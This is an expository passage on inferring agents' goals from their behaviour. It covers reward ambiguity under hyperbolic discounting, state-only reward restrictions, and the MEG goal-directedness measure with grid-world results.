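*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the difference with a gym membership. Buying the membership gives a reward of −1, exercising at the next step gives −16, and enjoying the benefits one step later gives 30. Going home at any point gives 0 and ends the episode. With k = 1, the complete plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks better than going home. But once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so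 going home looks better.

Such a person could behave in three ways. Someone who can commit in advance will buy the membership and exercise. Someone who doesn't foresee the change of mind will buy it and then go home, while someone who does foresee it won't buy it. The reward and the discounting are the same in each case, so the observer must also assume how the person deals with their future choices. This problem arises for every alternative to exponential discounting, because only weights proportional to γᵗ keep preferences consistent over time.

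An observer who assumes exponential discounting and ordinary optimality will misinterpret the person who buys a membership and goes home. If going home has a reward of 0, buying must have a reward of at least 0 to be worthwhile, so the observer will conclude that the person doesn't mind paying for an unused membership.

The ambiguity in the reward also changes form, because potential shaping relies on the v terms cancelling along a path. Hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on don't shrink by a constant factor, so no single γ in the shaping term makes v cancel at every step. Skalse and Abate develop three models of behaviour for agents with general discounting and characterise the ambiguity for each. They find that behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy. For a soft-optimal agent with a known exponential discount, by contrast,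 any reward in the shaping class gives the correct optimal policy.

### Restricting the reward, or changing the world

One reply to the triviality argument is to restrict which rewards are allowed. Requiring rewards to depend only on the state usually excludes log π, which also depends on the action. With n states and k actions, a policy has n(k − 1) free numbers, while a state-only reward has n, one of which is a constant that doesn't affect behaviour. With ten actions, policies that fit a state-only reward are therefore a tiny subset of all policies. With two actions, the restriction removes only one of the policy's n free numbers, so fitting a state-only reward is much weaker evidence about the agent's goals.

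The restriction doesn't sort the examples as one might hope. The thermostat passes. The coin-tosser also passes, with a constant reward, and the agent that confuses its two actions passes with the opposite of its true reward. The original translator fails even though she plans perfectly, because she values working while rested rather than being in a particular state.

A second reply is to require that the reward predict behaviour in new circumstances. Suppose an electrician replaces the heater with a unit that cools the room when it is on and warms it when it is off. A soft-optimal agent that valued comfort and knew about the change would leave the unit off in a cold room nine times out of ten. The thermostat still turns it on nine times out of ten, so the state-only reward predicts the wrong behaviour. The reward log π always predicts the old policy, so it predicts the thermostat's behaviour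 correctly. When log π predicts behaviour better than a reward for outcomes does, this suggests that the agent is following a fixed rule.

This test can show whether an agent adjusts its actions to bring about a certain outcome, but it cannot distinguish (p, R) from (−p, −R), because both pairs give the same predictions everywhere.

### How much better than chance?

One can ask how well a goal predicts what an agent does, instead of whether the agent has a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. The paper's measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.

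The measure starts with a utility function U, which plays the role of the reward. For each level of expected utility that an agent could achieve, from the worst to the best, it finds the most random policy with that level. In a Markov decision process with a fixed number of steps, these are the soft-optimal policies π_β for U, where β = 1/λ. The score of a policy π with k actions is

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[Σ_t (log π_β(a_t|s_t) − log(1/k))].

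The score is the improvement in log-probability over a forecast that treats all actions as equally likely. Because the observer chooses the best β, they don't need to know the agent's temperature, and doubling U leaves the score unchanged.

For example, a mouse in the middle of a corridor can see whether cheese is to its left or right, and walks towards it with probability 0.8. Let U be 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 otherwise. The best β is log 2, for which the softmax policy also walks towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random forecast, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two actions. If U rewards a comfortable room an hour later, the noisy thermostat scores 0.37 for its decision in a cold room, so by this measure it is more goal-directed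 than the first mouse.

The coin-tosser scores zero for every utility function, and any agent whose actions cannot affect U scores zero for U. Because β can be negative, a mouse that avoids the cheese four times out of five also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such agents a negative score, but they keep the unsigned version for simplicity. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal competently from pursuing the opposite goal incompetently.

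When the goal is unknown, the score is the highest that any utility function in a chosen class achieves. If the class contains every function of states and actions, the triviality argument applies again, because the utility log π predicts the policy perfectly. The score for each decision is then log k minus the policy's entropy, so it measures only how far the behaviour is from random, and every deterministic policy gets the maximum. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining utility over variables that exclude the agent's own actions, such as the states. For the same reason, they warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes would not be very informative.

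They tested the measure in a small grid world, where the agent must reach a goal along the edge of a cliff while wind sometimes blows it towards the drop. In one experiment, they made a good policy take random actions increasingly often. In the other, they made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four. They scored each policy against its true reward, and also used a small neural network to search for the utility function on states that gave the policy the highest score.

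| Policy | Score for the true reward | Highest score found |
|---|---|---|
| Random action 10% of the time | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Random action 50% of the time | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| Random action 90% of the time | 0.008 | 0.091 |
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the agent becomes more random, as they should. For optimal policies, the score for the true reward mostly falls as the goal gets larger, though it rises slightly at the last step. MacDermott and colleagues explain the overall fall by noting that when many policies do well at a task, success is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming for it. In the row for the one-square goal, the search scored lower than the true reward. Since the true reward also depends only on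 the state, the search probably missed the best utility function. The method guarantees only a lower bound.

When the goal is four squares, the best utility function found scores 35.4, almost twice the score of the reward for which the policy is optimal. The agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its route better. The measure gives strong evidence of a goal here, but the highest-scoring goal is narrower than the true one.

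The measure also tends to give higher scores to means than to ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions affect a distant outcome only through some intermediate variables, its score for those variables is at least as high as its score for the outcome. Suppose someone saves money only to buy a house, and her decisions affect whether she owns the house only through the money she has. She would score at least as high for having money as for owning the house. This makes goals easier to detect, since one needn't follow an agent indefinitely, but it doesn't show what the agent ultimately wants.

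The score also depends on the situations the agent encounters. Two policies that behave differently only in the starting state can lead the agent to different parts of the world and get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberately changing the agent's environment and then testing it may help separate true goals from ones that merely happen to fit. They also see possible advantages in studying the agent's internal mechanism.

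Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of how looking inside an agent could help identify its goals. Alice is playing poker against Bob, and her hand loses only if he holds the two remaining tens. This is unlikely, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. If Alice were a computer program, one could tell which by checking whether it estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, or from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are bad. This works only if the program's variables represent what their names suggest, and for a human Alice one would first have to find the corresponding parts of her brain.
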